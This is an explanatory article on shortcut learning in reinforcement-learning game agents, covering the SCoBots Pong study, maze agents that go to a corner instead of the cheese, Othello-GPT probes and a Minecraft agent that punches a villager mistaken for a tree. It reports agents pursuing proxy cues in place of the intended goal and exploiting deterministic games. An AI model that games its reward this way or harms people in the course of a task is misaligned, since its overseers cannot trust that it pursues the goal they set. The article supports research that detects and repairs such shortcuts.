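# Shortcuts in Game-Playing Agents That Depend on Relations, Timing or Combinations of Objects

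## What is an object-centric vocabulary, and what can be missing from it?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the outcome. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In a deep agent, the policy is a neural network that takes raw screen pixels as input. Deep agents play many video games well, but nobody can work out the reasons for a move from the numbers inside the network.

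One way to let a person follow an agent's choices is to describe each screen as a list of objects with properties such as position and colour, and have the agent choose its actions based on that list. This limits the agent to a fixed object-centric vocabulary, which is the set of objects, properties and, in some systems, relations between objects that a policy can use or its explanation can include. This is a problem when a decision depends on something the vocabulary has no entry for, such as the gap between two objects, the moment at which something happened, or several cues together.

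The Atari game Pong is simple enough to show all of this. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The agent moves the right paddle and the game moves the left one. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when it gets past its own, and final scores run from −21 to 21. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software for training agents on such games, lists six actions for Pong, although only moving the paddle up or down makes a difference. The agent can observe either a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels (100,800 numbers) or the 128 bytes of the console's memory.

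### From the screen to a list of objects

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) released *OCAtari*, software that runs Atari games and provides a list of the objects on the screen along with the picture. They define an object as any small element the agent can interact with. The list gives each object's category, position (x and y), width, height and colour. A property here is a value attached to one object. The documentation of OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* also lists the object's position at the previous time step.

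The software can fill the list in two ways. The slower method searches the picture for patches of known colours. In Pong the opponent's paddle and the score digits share a colour, so the method also uses the region of the screen where each can appear. The other method is about fifty times faster and computes the list from the 128 bytes of memory. To find out what each byte represents, the researchers used the colour method to track objects while people, random agents and trained agents played, then correlated each object property with each byte. They also overwrote bytes and watched what changed on the screen.

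For Pong the result is five objects: the ball, two paddles and two scores. The memory method also lists objects that the game is not drawing at that instant. With a trained deep agent at the controls, the two methods agreed on the agent's own paddle every time, but only 76% of the balls that the memory method listed had a match in the picture. Leaving out sizes, colours and scores, one moment of play might look like this (the numbers are invented, and y counts downwards from the top of the screen):

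| Object | x | y | previous x | previous y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 80 | 100 | 76 | 98 |
| Agent's paddle | 140 | 120 | 140 | 120 |
| Opponent's paddle | 16 | 98 | 16 | 96 |

### From objects to relations to an action

Such a list does not by itself make a policy readable, since a large network could take it as input and stay as opaque as before. A concept bottleneck goes further by passing all information through a layer of human-readable values before the model gives its output. In image classification, where the idea became established, a first function $g$ turns an image $x \in \mathbb{R}^D$ into $k$ concept values $c \in \mathbb{R}^k$, and a second function $f$ computes the label from $c$ alone, so everything that determines the label is in those $k$ values.

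Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put two such layers in a row and called the result Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Their reason for the second layer was that earlier bottleneck models described objects one at a time, while playing a game usually requires comparing them. They write the whole policy as a chain:

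$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu_{\mathcal F}\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the last few frames at time $t$. The object extractor $\omega$ turns them into $\Omega_t$, a list of objects with their properties. The main experiments use OCAtari as the extractor, so the lists contain almost no errors. The researchers also tried a less accurate extractor, with a 5% chance of missing an object and random shifts with a standard deviation of three pixels. Neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game tested except Kangaroo.

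The relation extractor $\mu_{\mathcal F}$ comes next. It does not learn anything. People write a set $\mathcal F$ of functions in advance, the extractor applies each of them to the objects, and the results form one long list of numbers, $\Gamma_t$. Each relation function has the form

$$f : O^k \to \mathbb{R}^n,$$

which means that it takes a fixed number $k$ of objects and returns $n$ numbers. The vertical distance between two paddles takes two objects and returns one number, so $k=2$ and $n=1$. In the table it is $120 - 98 = 22$ pixels. Velocity takes one object and returns two numbers, one for each direction. That works because each object's entry includes its previous position, and for the ball it gives $(80-76,\ 100-98) = (4, 2)$ pixels per step.

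The formal definition of a relation is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since with $k=1$ it includes a function that only returns an object's colour. The entries that matter for shortcuts are relations in a stricter sense, meaning values computed from two or more objects, or from one object at two moments. The set $\mathcal F$ can also contain the identity function, which returns a single property unchanged, so the agent can still act on an object's position directly.

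Finally, the action selector $\rho$ uses $\Gamma_t$ to pick the action $a_t$, with no other access to the screen. This restriction makes the design attractive for finding shortcuts, but it also makes the selector depend on what people put into $\mathcal F$.

### From a small network to a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues want the selector itself to be a decision tree so that people can read it. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes a decision tree as dividing the possible inputs step by step, each time comparing one feature with one cutoff value. For example, a branch of the SCoBots tree for the game Skiing sends the skier right when the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is above 15 pixels.

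Trees are hard to train by reward directly, while neural networks are easy. So Delfosse and colleagues first train a small network on $\Gamma_t$, with two layers of 64 units, and then train a tree to imitate its actions. The outcome is a distilled tree. They use a procedure called VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works in rounds:

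1. Let the current policy play some games and record the situations it meets. In the opening round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every recorded situation with the action that the network would take there, and add it to a growing collection.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, favouring situations in which a mistake is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to that training set.

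After the final round the procedure keeps the tree that does best. Letting the tree play matters because its small errors lead to situations that the network would seldom reach by itself, and the tree has to learn what to do there too. The weight in the third step is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward that the network can expect from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on as usual. With the ball at the far side of the Pong screen the difference is small, since a wrong move leaves time to recover. Just before the ball reaches the paddle it is large.

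In Pong, 80 rounds of ten games each with the weighting gave Bastani and colleagues a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score of 21. Imitation without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Even 769 nodes is a lot to read, though. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can always look up which rules led to an action in a VIPER tree, but cannot work through a deep tree unaided.

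A distilled tree is a policy in its own right and may differ from the network it was extracted from. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in their test games. A formal check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail there. Such differences are a problem for anyone who wants the tree to explain the network, but less of a problem for SCoBots, because the tree itself plays the game.

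### Shortcuts, and four ways to miss them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder testing conditions. In a game, a shortcut earns reward during training by relying on a cue that may not hold when the game changes. For example, the Pong agents learned to place their paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An object list does not prevent shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that object-based inputs help mainly when a game's appearance changes, and that shortcuts persist when its dynamics change.

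Whether a reader can spot a shortcut depends on what the vocabulary leaves out. The mildest omission is a relation that anyone could compute from the listed properties. For example, the table above gives the heights of both paddles but not the 22-pixel difference between them. If the policy relies on it, an explanation limited to single properties can include one or both heights but not the difference. A neural network can do the subtraction internally, but a decision tree that tests one value at a time needs many splits to approximate it.

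Adding distances and velocities to the vocabulary still leaves out composite features, which are values or conditions built from several properties or relations. Where the ball will arrive is a good example. As long as it does not bounce off a wall on the way, it reaches the agent's side at height

$$y_{\text{arrival}} = y_{\text{ball}} + v_y\,\frac{x_{\text{paddle}} - x_{\text{ball}}}{v_x} = 100 + 2 \cdot \frac{140-80}{4} = 130.$$

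The agent's paddle is at vertical position 120. The ball is now 20 pixels above the paddle but will arrive 10 pixels below it. An agent that uses the arrival height should move down, but a reader who knows only the current distance between ball and paddle would expect it to move up.

A composite can also be a set of conditions that must all hold at once. In the code of JAXAtari, a re-implementation of the Atari games, the ball hits the opponent's paddle only if it is level with the paddle horizontally, is travelling left and overlaps the paddle vertically. The code then sorts hits by which fifth of the paddle the ball met. Delfosse and colleagues think a shot is likely to beat the opponent only if the ball meets the outer three pixels at either end of the 16-pixel paddle.

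The gap and the arrival height can both be computed from values already in the table, without looking at the screen again. The vocabulary lacks a way to express them, but someone who suspects the right formula can add it to $\mathcal F$.

Whether a vocabulary can express facts about timing and history depends on how far back the list goes. Two positions are enough to calculate a velocity, but not an acceleration, which takes three, or how long the opponent's paddle has been still. The properties that SCoBots use go back only to the previous position. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree more history for the agent's own paddle by including its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The deep agents in the SCoBots comparison read four frames at once, so they could in principle act on an acceleration that a two-position vocabulary cannot express.

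If an object is missing from the list, its information is lost, and no formula over the remaining entries is certain to recover it. If the policy has to act through the vocabulary, as in SCoBots, the missing object can affect the action only through something else that varies with it. Researchers use this deliberately when they prune the vocabulary, removing objects, properties or relations so that the policy cannot use them. If the vocabulary serves only to explain an agent that sees the whole screen, the explanation may leave out what the agent relies on.

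The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues has no input for the opponent. Its input describes only the ball and the agent's own paddle (the paper calls it seven-dimensional but lists eight values). The tree still scores 21, so a good Pong policy does not need the opponent's position. But the network that supplied the tree's training labels worked from images that included the opponent. If that network was following the opponent's paddle, no branch of the tree could show it.

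OCAtari also leaves out Pong's walls, since it treats them as background. This does little harm, because the walls never move and an agent can learn where they are during training. Its developers expect more difficulty in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze determines which moves are possible but isn't stored in the console's memory, so OCAtari can't extract it from there.

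## How was the paddle shortcut in Pong found?

Delfosse and colleagues trained Pong agents whose inputs included the opponent's paddle and its distance from the agent's own paddle. When the researchers read one of the resulting decision trees, they found that it used this distance where a person would use the ball.

### The agents and their scores

The study by Delfosse and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, covered Pong and eight other Atari games: Asterix, Bowling, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Seaquest, Skiing and Tennis. For each game, the researchers trained a deep agent and two kinds of SCoBots. The unguided SCoBots could use the whole vocabulary. For the guided ones, the researchers first removed whatever they considered unimportant for the game, and in some games they also added rewards.

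All the agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Each run lasted 20 million frames, and every configuration had three runs with different random seeds. The researchers then took the best saved checkpoint from each run and had it play five games on each of four test seeds, which makes 60 games per configuration. For Pong, the average scores were:

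| Player | Score (from −21 to 21) |
|---|---|
| Unguided SCoBots | 17.2 ± 1.9 |
| Guided SCoBots | 17.5 ± 1.8 |
| Deep agent | 16.4 ± 1.5 |
| Human reference | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers put random play at 0 and the human reference at 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

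On this scale the unguided SCoBots reach about 107, the guided ones 108 and the deep agent 105. The game scores stay below 21 partly because this version of the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses, which makes precise play harder. On an older version, the deep agent averaged 20.9.

The scores come from checkpoints saved during training, so the SCoBots figures are probably for the small networks before they were distilled into trees. The researchers report that the guided trees also did at least as well as the deep agents on all nine games. All these agents therefore looked like good Pong players, and no one could tell from the scores whether an agent was following the ball or something else.

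### The path to "up"

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tests the tree applied at one moment of play, when the unguided Pong agent moved its paddle up. Their diagram contains six conditions. In these, $D(A,B).y$ is the signed vertical distance between objects A and B, "Player" is the agent's paddle and "Enemy" is the opponent's.

| Condition | What it compares |
|---|---|
| $D(\text{Ball},\text{Player}).y$ greater than −3, 58, 63 and 72 (four conditions) | The ball's height with the agent's paddle |
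| $\text{Player}.y \le 116$ | The agent's paddle with a fixed height |
| $D(\text{Enemy},\text{Player}).y > 8$ | The opponent's paddle with the agent's paddle |

The condition on the two paddles appears next to the action. Its meaning depends on the order of subtraction in $D(A,B)$. In the Skiing tree, the skier moves right when the distance from the skier to the flag is positive, so $D(A,B)$ must be the position of $B$ minus the position of $A$. Because y increases downwards, a value above 8 means that the agent's paddle is more than 8 pixels lower than the opponent's. Moving up brings the paddles level.

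On their conference poster, Delfosse and colleagues explain that the player goes up because its vertical distance to the enemy is positive. They present this as a case of misalignment, in which the agent pursues something other than the intended goal of returning the ball. In the published paper, they conclude that the agent is largely ignoring the ball, but in the preprint they claim only that it ignores the ball's position to a certain degree.

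The cautious version fits the diagram better. Four of the six conditions are about the ball, and together they require only that it be more than 72 pixels above the agent's paddle. An agent that used only the ball's position would also move up in that situation. The path shows that the gap between the paddles helps decide the action, but not how often the tree depends on that gap over a whole game, or what the agent would do if the ball and the opponent were in different places. An overview diagram in the same paper lists similar rules, with a cutoff of 24 pixels for the gap between the paddles, so the comparison does not seem to be limited to one branch.

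### Why copying the opponent works

A person who plays Pong also watches the opponent, to hit the ball where the opponent isn't. The tree instead uses the opponent's height to move the agent's paddle to the same height. That would be a strange way to play if the opponent's height had nothing to do with the ball.

The researchers therefore looked more closely at how the opponent moves. They found that the game makes it follow the ball's vertical position with a small delay. If the delay is $\delta$, then

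$$y_{\text{opponent}}(t) \approx y_{\text{ball}}(t-\delta),$$

and the opponent's paddle differs from the ball only by the distance that the ball has moved vertically during the delay. The invented moment of play from the previous section shows how little that can be. The ball is at height 100, having just come from 98, and the opponent's paddle is at 98. With its own paddle at 120, an agent that follows the ball has to move up by 20 pixels and one that copies the opponent has to move up by 22. A paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an error of two pixels seldom costs a point.

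To measure the match, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, which gives 10,000 pairs. They computed three correlation coefficients:

- Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits the pairs, was 0.996. A linear formula that takes only the opponent's height would account for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height.
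- Spearman's coefficient, which does the same for ranks instead of heights, was 0.995.
- Kendall's coefficient was 0.964. It compares every two recorded moments and counts how often the ball and the paddle moved in the same direction between them. Leaving ties aside, 0.964 means that they did so about 98% of the time.

These figures come from random play, in which the agent loses almost every point. The opponent's paddle may follow the ball less closely in games with a trained agent, because a trained agent wins points by hitting shots that the opponent fails to reach. But these misses would rarely teach an agent to stop copying the paddle, because the point ends when the opponent misses and the agent has no shot to return.

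A close correlation explains why copying the opponent works well enough, but not why an agent would do that instead of following the ball, whose position is also in the vocabulary. The researchers suggest that the ball is a less reliable cue because it flickers (the game does not draw it in every frame). This is plausible for the deep agent, which sees only pixels, but less convincing for the SCoBots, whose object lists come from the console's memory and so include the ball even when the game does not draw it. The researchers did not test this by training an agent on a game without flicker, so the preference remains unexplained.

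### Changing the opponent

An agent that positions its paddle based on the opponent's paddle should fail when the opponent's position no longer indicates where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues tested this with two modified games from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, without retraining the agents on either.

In NoEnemy the opponent's paddle is invisible but still returns the ball. The ball looks and moves as before, so an agent that follows the ball would have no trouble. Both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random policies. The deep agent, which had scored above the human reference in the original game, could not catch the ball. The researchers repeated the test with deep agents trained with a different algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), and saw similar drops. So the problem does not come from the SCoBots design or from PPO.

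Networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar input, and a screen without a left paddle is unlike anything in the network's training, which weakens the test a little. The collapse shows that the agents needed to see the opponent for some reason, but it does not prove that they were matching its height.

LazyEnemy is a better answer to that objection, because every object stays on the screen. The opponent plays normally until it has returned the ball, then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which is when the agent has to get its paddle into place. An agent that copies the opponent would stop at the height of the opponent's last hit, but the ball may arrive somewhere else. TU Darmstadt's later summary of the research, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, reports that deep agents with perfect scores in ordinary Pong performed worse against the lazier opponent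 and chose counterintuitive actions. The group has since run tests of this kind on many more agents.

### What the importance maps had suggested

Importance maps, the usual way to check a deep agent's reasons, had not revealed the shortcut before these tests. An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's chosen action. Delfosse and colleagues produced these maps for deep agents trained with PPO or DQN, including two DQN variants with different activation functions (the formulas a network applies at each unit). The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

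That is what we would hope to see from a good player, who has to meet the ball with one paddle and send it past the other. But the same agents failed in NoEnemy. Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the granularity of importance maps and their faithfulness, meaning whether they reflect what the network computes.

The second doubt is better supported than the first. A network that compares the heights of the two paddles, and sometimes uses the ball, depends on all three objects, so a perfectly faithful map would highlight all three. But the map would not show how the network combines them. An agent that looks at the opponent to copy it could produce the same map as one that looks at the opponent to aim away from it. The tree was more useful because one of its conditions contained the gap between the paddles, with a sign and a cutoff, so a reader could work out which way the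 agent would move.

### Two repairs

The simplest repair was to prune the information given to the agent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with colours, orientation and several relations that Pong does not require, such as the straight-line distance between objects. They then trained a new agent, listed as guided SCoBots in the table of scores, using only each object's class, current and previous position, and velocity, and the horizontal and vertical distances between objects.

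The guided agent scored 17.5, against 17.2 for the unguided one, so being unable to see the opponent did not measurably lower its score. The researchers explain that it can win by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch, wherever the opponent is. It also trained faster, taking 5 hours 42 minutes, compared with 7 hours 41 minutes for the unguided SCoBots and almost 11 hours for the deep agent.

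It also played well in NoEnemy, but this follows from the design. NoEnemy and ordinary Pong are the same game to an agent with no entry for the opponent, because the opponent returns the ball in both and the agent cannot see the opponent in either. The score of 17.5 in ordinary Pong is the informative result, because it means that the unguided agents did not need to rely on the opponent and could have learned to follow the ball instead.

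Delfosse and colleagues also describe a smaller change, which keeps the opponent in the object list but stops the relation extractor from computing the vertical distance between the paddles. This would make the shortcut harder to learn but still possible, because the small network that picks the actions during training could compute the distance from the paddles' vertical positions. It can't do this if the opponent is removed from the list.

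The other repair left the opponent in place and changed the reward. SCoBots allow people to build an additional reward out of any values in the relation list $\Gamma_t$:

$$R^{\exp}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t}\, g_t$$

Each $g_t$ is one value from the list, and its weight $\alpha_{g_t}$ sets how much the agent gains or loses from it. For Pong, the researchers used a penalty proportional to the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball.

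They introduced this penalty for a different purpose, which was to help a beginner find its first points. The paddle's six outer pixels, which give the steep shots, are a small part of the 156-pixel vertical range, and the opponent still catches about 22% of those shots. That leaves a chance of

$$\frac{6}{156} \times 0.78 \approx 3\%$$

per attempt, or about 33 attempts for each point. In an experiment a random agent needed 2,230 steps on average to win one. With the penalty, a beginning agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

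Delfosse and colleagues then noticed that agents trained with the penalty did not rely on the opponent to master the game, though they attach no score to this observation. It is a little surprising, because an agent that copies the opponent is also almost always close to the ball's height and so avoids nearly all of the penalty. In the invented moment above, a paddle level with the opponent's would be two pixels from the ball. Perhaps those two pixels are enough over millions of frames, or perhaps the agent discovers the ball earlier when every step carries a reward that depends on it. Unlike pruning, which makes the opponent unavailable to the agent, the penalty only makes the ball a more attractive cue.

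### What people had to add

Both repairs depended on someone recognising the gap between the paddles as a problem, and the tree did not show why it was one. None of the six conditions compares the ball with the opponent's paddle. The vocabulary could express that comparison, but an agent that copies the opponent has no use for it, so the tree need not include it. The researchers learned by watching the game that the opponent follows the ball, and the correlations came from a separate recording of random play.

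The discovery may also have involved some luck in which cue the tree tested. When the ball and the opponent's paddle are at such similar heights, a tree could imitate a network's actions almost as well by testing the ball instead. A person reading that tree would have had little reason to study the opponent.

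## Which other game agents depend on relations, timing or combinations?

Pong has few moving objects, and its agents' shortcut relied on a single distance between two of them. Agents in other games also base decisions on distances, on several conditions at once or on how much time has passed. Some of these agents follow shortcuts, while others use a relation because the rules of the game require it. An explanation of the second kind is wrong only if its vocabulary leaves out that relation.

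### Distances in a maze

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agents often ignored it and went to the corner. This shortcut had earned reward in training only because the cheese was there.

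The agents did not always take it, however. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied why one of them went to the cheese in some new mazes and to the corner in others. This deep agent had 3.5 million parameters and had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five by five squares.

They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and looked for the decision square in each, which is the place where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They discarded mazes without one, along with mazes that had the cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239 runs the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so someone who always predicts "cheese" is right that often. The researchers then tried to do better with eleven measurements of the maze, taken one at a time. Ten were distances, either in a straight line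 or in steps along the maze's corridors. The other was how far the cheese lies from the bottom-left of the grid, which depends on the cheese's position alone. Some of the results were:

| Measurement used to predict the agent's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight line from cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Steps from cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
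| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese's position (distance from bottom-left) | 71.3% |
| Straight line from decision square to top-right square | 71.2% |

The cheese's own position did not help, at least in this form. That is a weak test of single properties, because it squeezes two coordinates into one number, and a model with both coordinates might have done better. The distances from the cheese to the other two places did help. Mini and colleagues combined the three in the top rows using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

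$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + w_3 d_3)}}$$

The $d$s are the three distances, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the agent's behaviour. The regression predicted 82.4% of the choices. All three weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the decision square.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three distances than for others. Removing the distance from cheese to corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Those two, the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, are hard to tell apart because they have a correlation of 0.886. To separate them, Mini and colleagues edited a maze to lengthen the corridor to the cheese while keeping the straight-line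 distances the same. The agent became far less likely to go for the cheese, which is good evidence that the number of steps matters. The evidence for the straight-line distance to the cheese is weaker. Leaving it out made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, and its weight was zero or positive in four of the thirteen networks they compared.

None of this dependence comes from the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a rebuilt version of the maze for further experiments, notes that the best policy follows a shortest path to the cheese. An agent has to know the corridors to do that, but the cheese's distance from the corner should not affect whether the agent goes to it.

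This agent would be hard to describe in an object-centric vocabulary. A list of the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the corner is enough to compute the straight-line distance between any two of them, but the number of steps also depends on the walls, which lists like OCAtari's leave out. The decision square is the place where two paths through the maze split, not an object, so finding it requires working out both paths.

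At one layer of the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven grids of numbers, out of 128, that track where the cheese is. They replaced the numbers in these grids with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. This shows that the network uses the position of the cheese, but not that the effect depends on how close the cheese is to the corner. In the examples that the researchers show, numbers from a maze with the cheese near the corner draw the agent to that spot, while numbers from a maze with the cheese far from the corner leave it going to the corner as usual.

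Single properties can still explain much of an agent's behaviour in some mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object one score per agent and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object. These predictions were right about 90% of the time on pairs that had not been used to fit the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

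A list of properties seems to be enough here, but the test's design favours that result. Each preference is an average over 100 runs, so an agent that usually goes to the nearer object would only appear to have a weaker preference. Such averages would not show the effect of distance that mattered for the cheese agent.

### Whose disc is it?

Othello provides a clear example of a composite feature that researchers at first left out. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games. Its only task was to continue a list with a legal move. It is not a reinforcement learning agent and does not try to win. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal.

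Two people play Othello with black and white discs on a 64-square board. To make a legal move, a player has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a move's legality depends on the discs already on the board, Li and colleagues suspected that the model keeps track of the board internally. They tested this with probes, small classifiers that took the numbers inside the network as input and tried to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

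A linear probe, which can only add up the model's activations with fixed weights, was wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to as little as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the model represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. Their linear probe classified each square as empty, occupied by a disc of the player whose turn it is ("mine"), or occupied by a disc of the other player ("yours"). It reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a linear probe with the colour labels.

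The reason lies in how colour and turn combine. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. Then

$$m = c \cdot p$$

is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Suppose the network stores $m$ and $p$. The colour is still there, because $c = m \cdot p$, but a linear probe cannot multiply. It can only compute a score such as $\alpha m + \beta p + \gamma$, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

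| Disc | Player to move | $m$ | $p$ | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | $-\alpha - \beta + \gamma$ |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | $-\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | $\alpha - \beta + \gamma$ |

The two scores for black discs add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the two for white discs. No choice of weights works, because $\gamma$ would have to be positive for black and negative for white. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, which explains why it succeeded with the colour labels. The linear colour probe probably reached 75% because empty squares have the same label in both sets.

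A successful probe shows only that the information is in the network, and the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers along the direction their probe had found for "mine" or "yours", as if one disc had changed owner. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so the model does use the relative coding to choose its moves.

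Later research supports the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) made the same change of labels and reached 99.5%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the original question to seven language models and found that all seven learned the board layout, although that alone does not show how they encode colour.

Combining a disc's colour with whose turn it is isn't a shortcut, because any competent player needs both to tell whether a move is legal. The case is useful because the first vocabulary looked complete. It gave the colour of every disc, which describes the whole board, yet careful researchers who used it still concluded that there was nothing simple to find.

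The model may have a shortcut for the end of the game. From about mid-game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, so a cruder rule could do well, perhaps one that checks whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. They did not identify such a rule. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model still used that representation.

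### A villager mistaken for a tree

In one Minecraft agent, a combination of cues does act as a shortcut. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined VPT, one of the largest vision-based agents with public code, which plays well enough to make a diamond pickaxe. They altered its surroundings and found that it could mistake a villager for a tree trunk when the villager wore brown clothes and stood still under green leaves. The agent then punched the villager to death, the way players punch trees to collect wood.

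The description combines a colour, a position relative to another object and a lack of movement. Something brown and motionless under leaves is nearly always a trunk, so the combination works until a villager fits it. An explanation that gave only "brown" as the reason would suggest that the agent attacks every villager in brown. Testing whether the agent needs all three conditions would require removing them one at a time.

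### How much history a timing cue needs

Standing still is the simplest kind of timing cue, because two frames are enough to detect it. The speed and direction of the ball in Pong are cues of the same kind.

The last two frames may not be enough to determine the time since the serve. A ball can cross the same point at the same velocity on the second exchange of a rally and on the tenth, with the paddles in the same places. The last two frames are then identical, so a policy that uses only those frames has to treat the two situations alike. To distinguish them, the agent needs either a longer memory or something in the game that works as a clock.

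*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) compared agents with and without memory on a task adapted from experiments on how animals judge time. Both kinds learned the task, and in the agents with memory, some internal units came to act as counters. The agents without memory used strategies that the study likens to stigmergy, in which an animal leaves traces in its surroundings and later acts on them. An agent could similarly judge time by always walking the same route and using how far it has come.

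That possibility is a problem for a list of properties. A tree extracted from such an agent might test only the agent's own position, and a reader would mistake a rule about time for a rule about place. If the agent used a memory-based counter instead, the list would contain nothing to test. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) studies such counters by rewarding agents for marking a regular interval, for example every fourth frame, while showing them one frame at a time.

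### Playing from memory

In some games, an agent can get its timing right without measuring time. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and for a long time neither did the standard software for training agents on its games. Each game started from the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could memorize a sequence of actions and replay it.

Machado and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute. It stores its actions and observations from the start of the game in a tree, follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. It does not recognise similar situations. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

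Their remedy was sticky actions. At each step the game ignores the agent's new choice with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous action:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action that the agent has just chosen and $a_{t-1}$ the one before it. The researchers set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. If a memorised sequence requires ten changes of action at ten exact moments, the chance that all ten happen on time is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. For twenty changes it is 0.3%. The scores changed as follows:

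| Game | Brute, repeatable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, repeatable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

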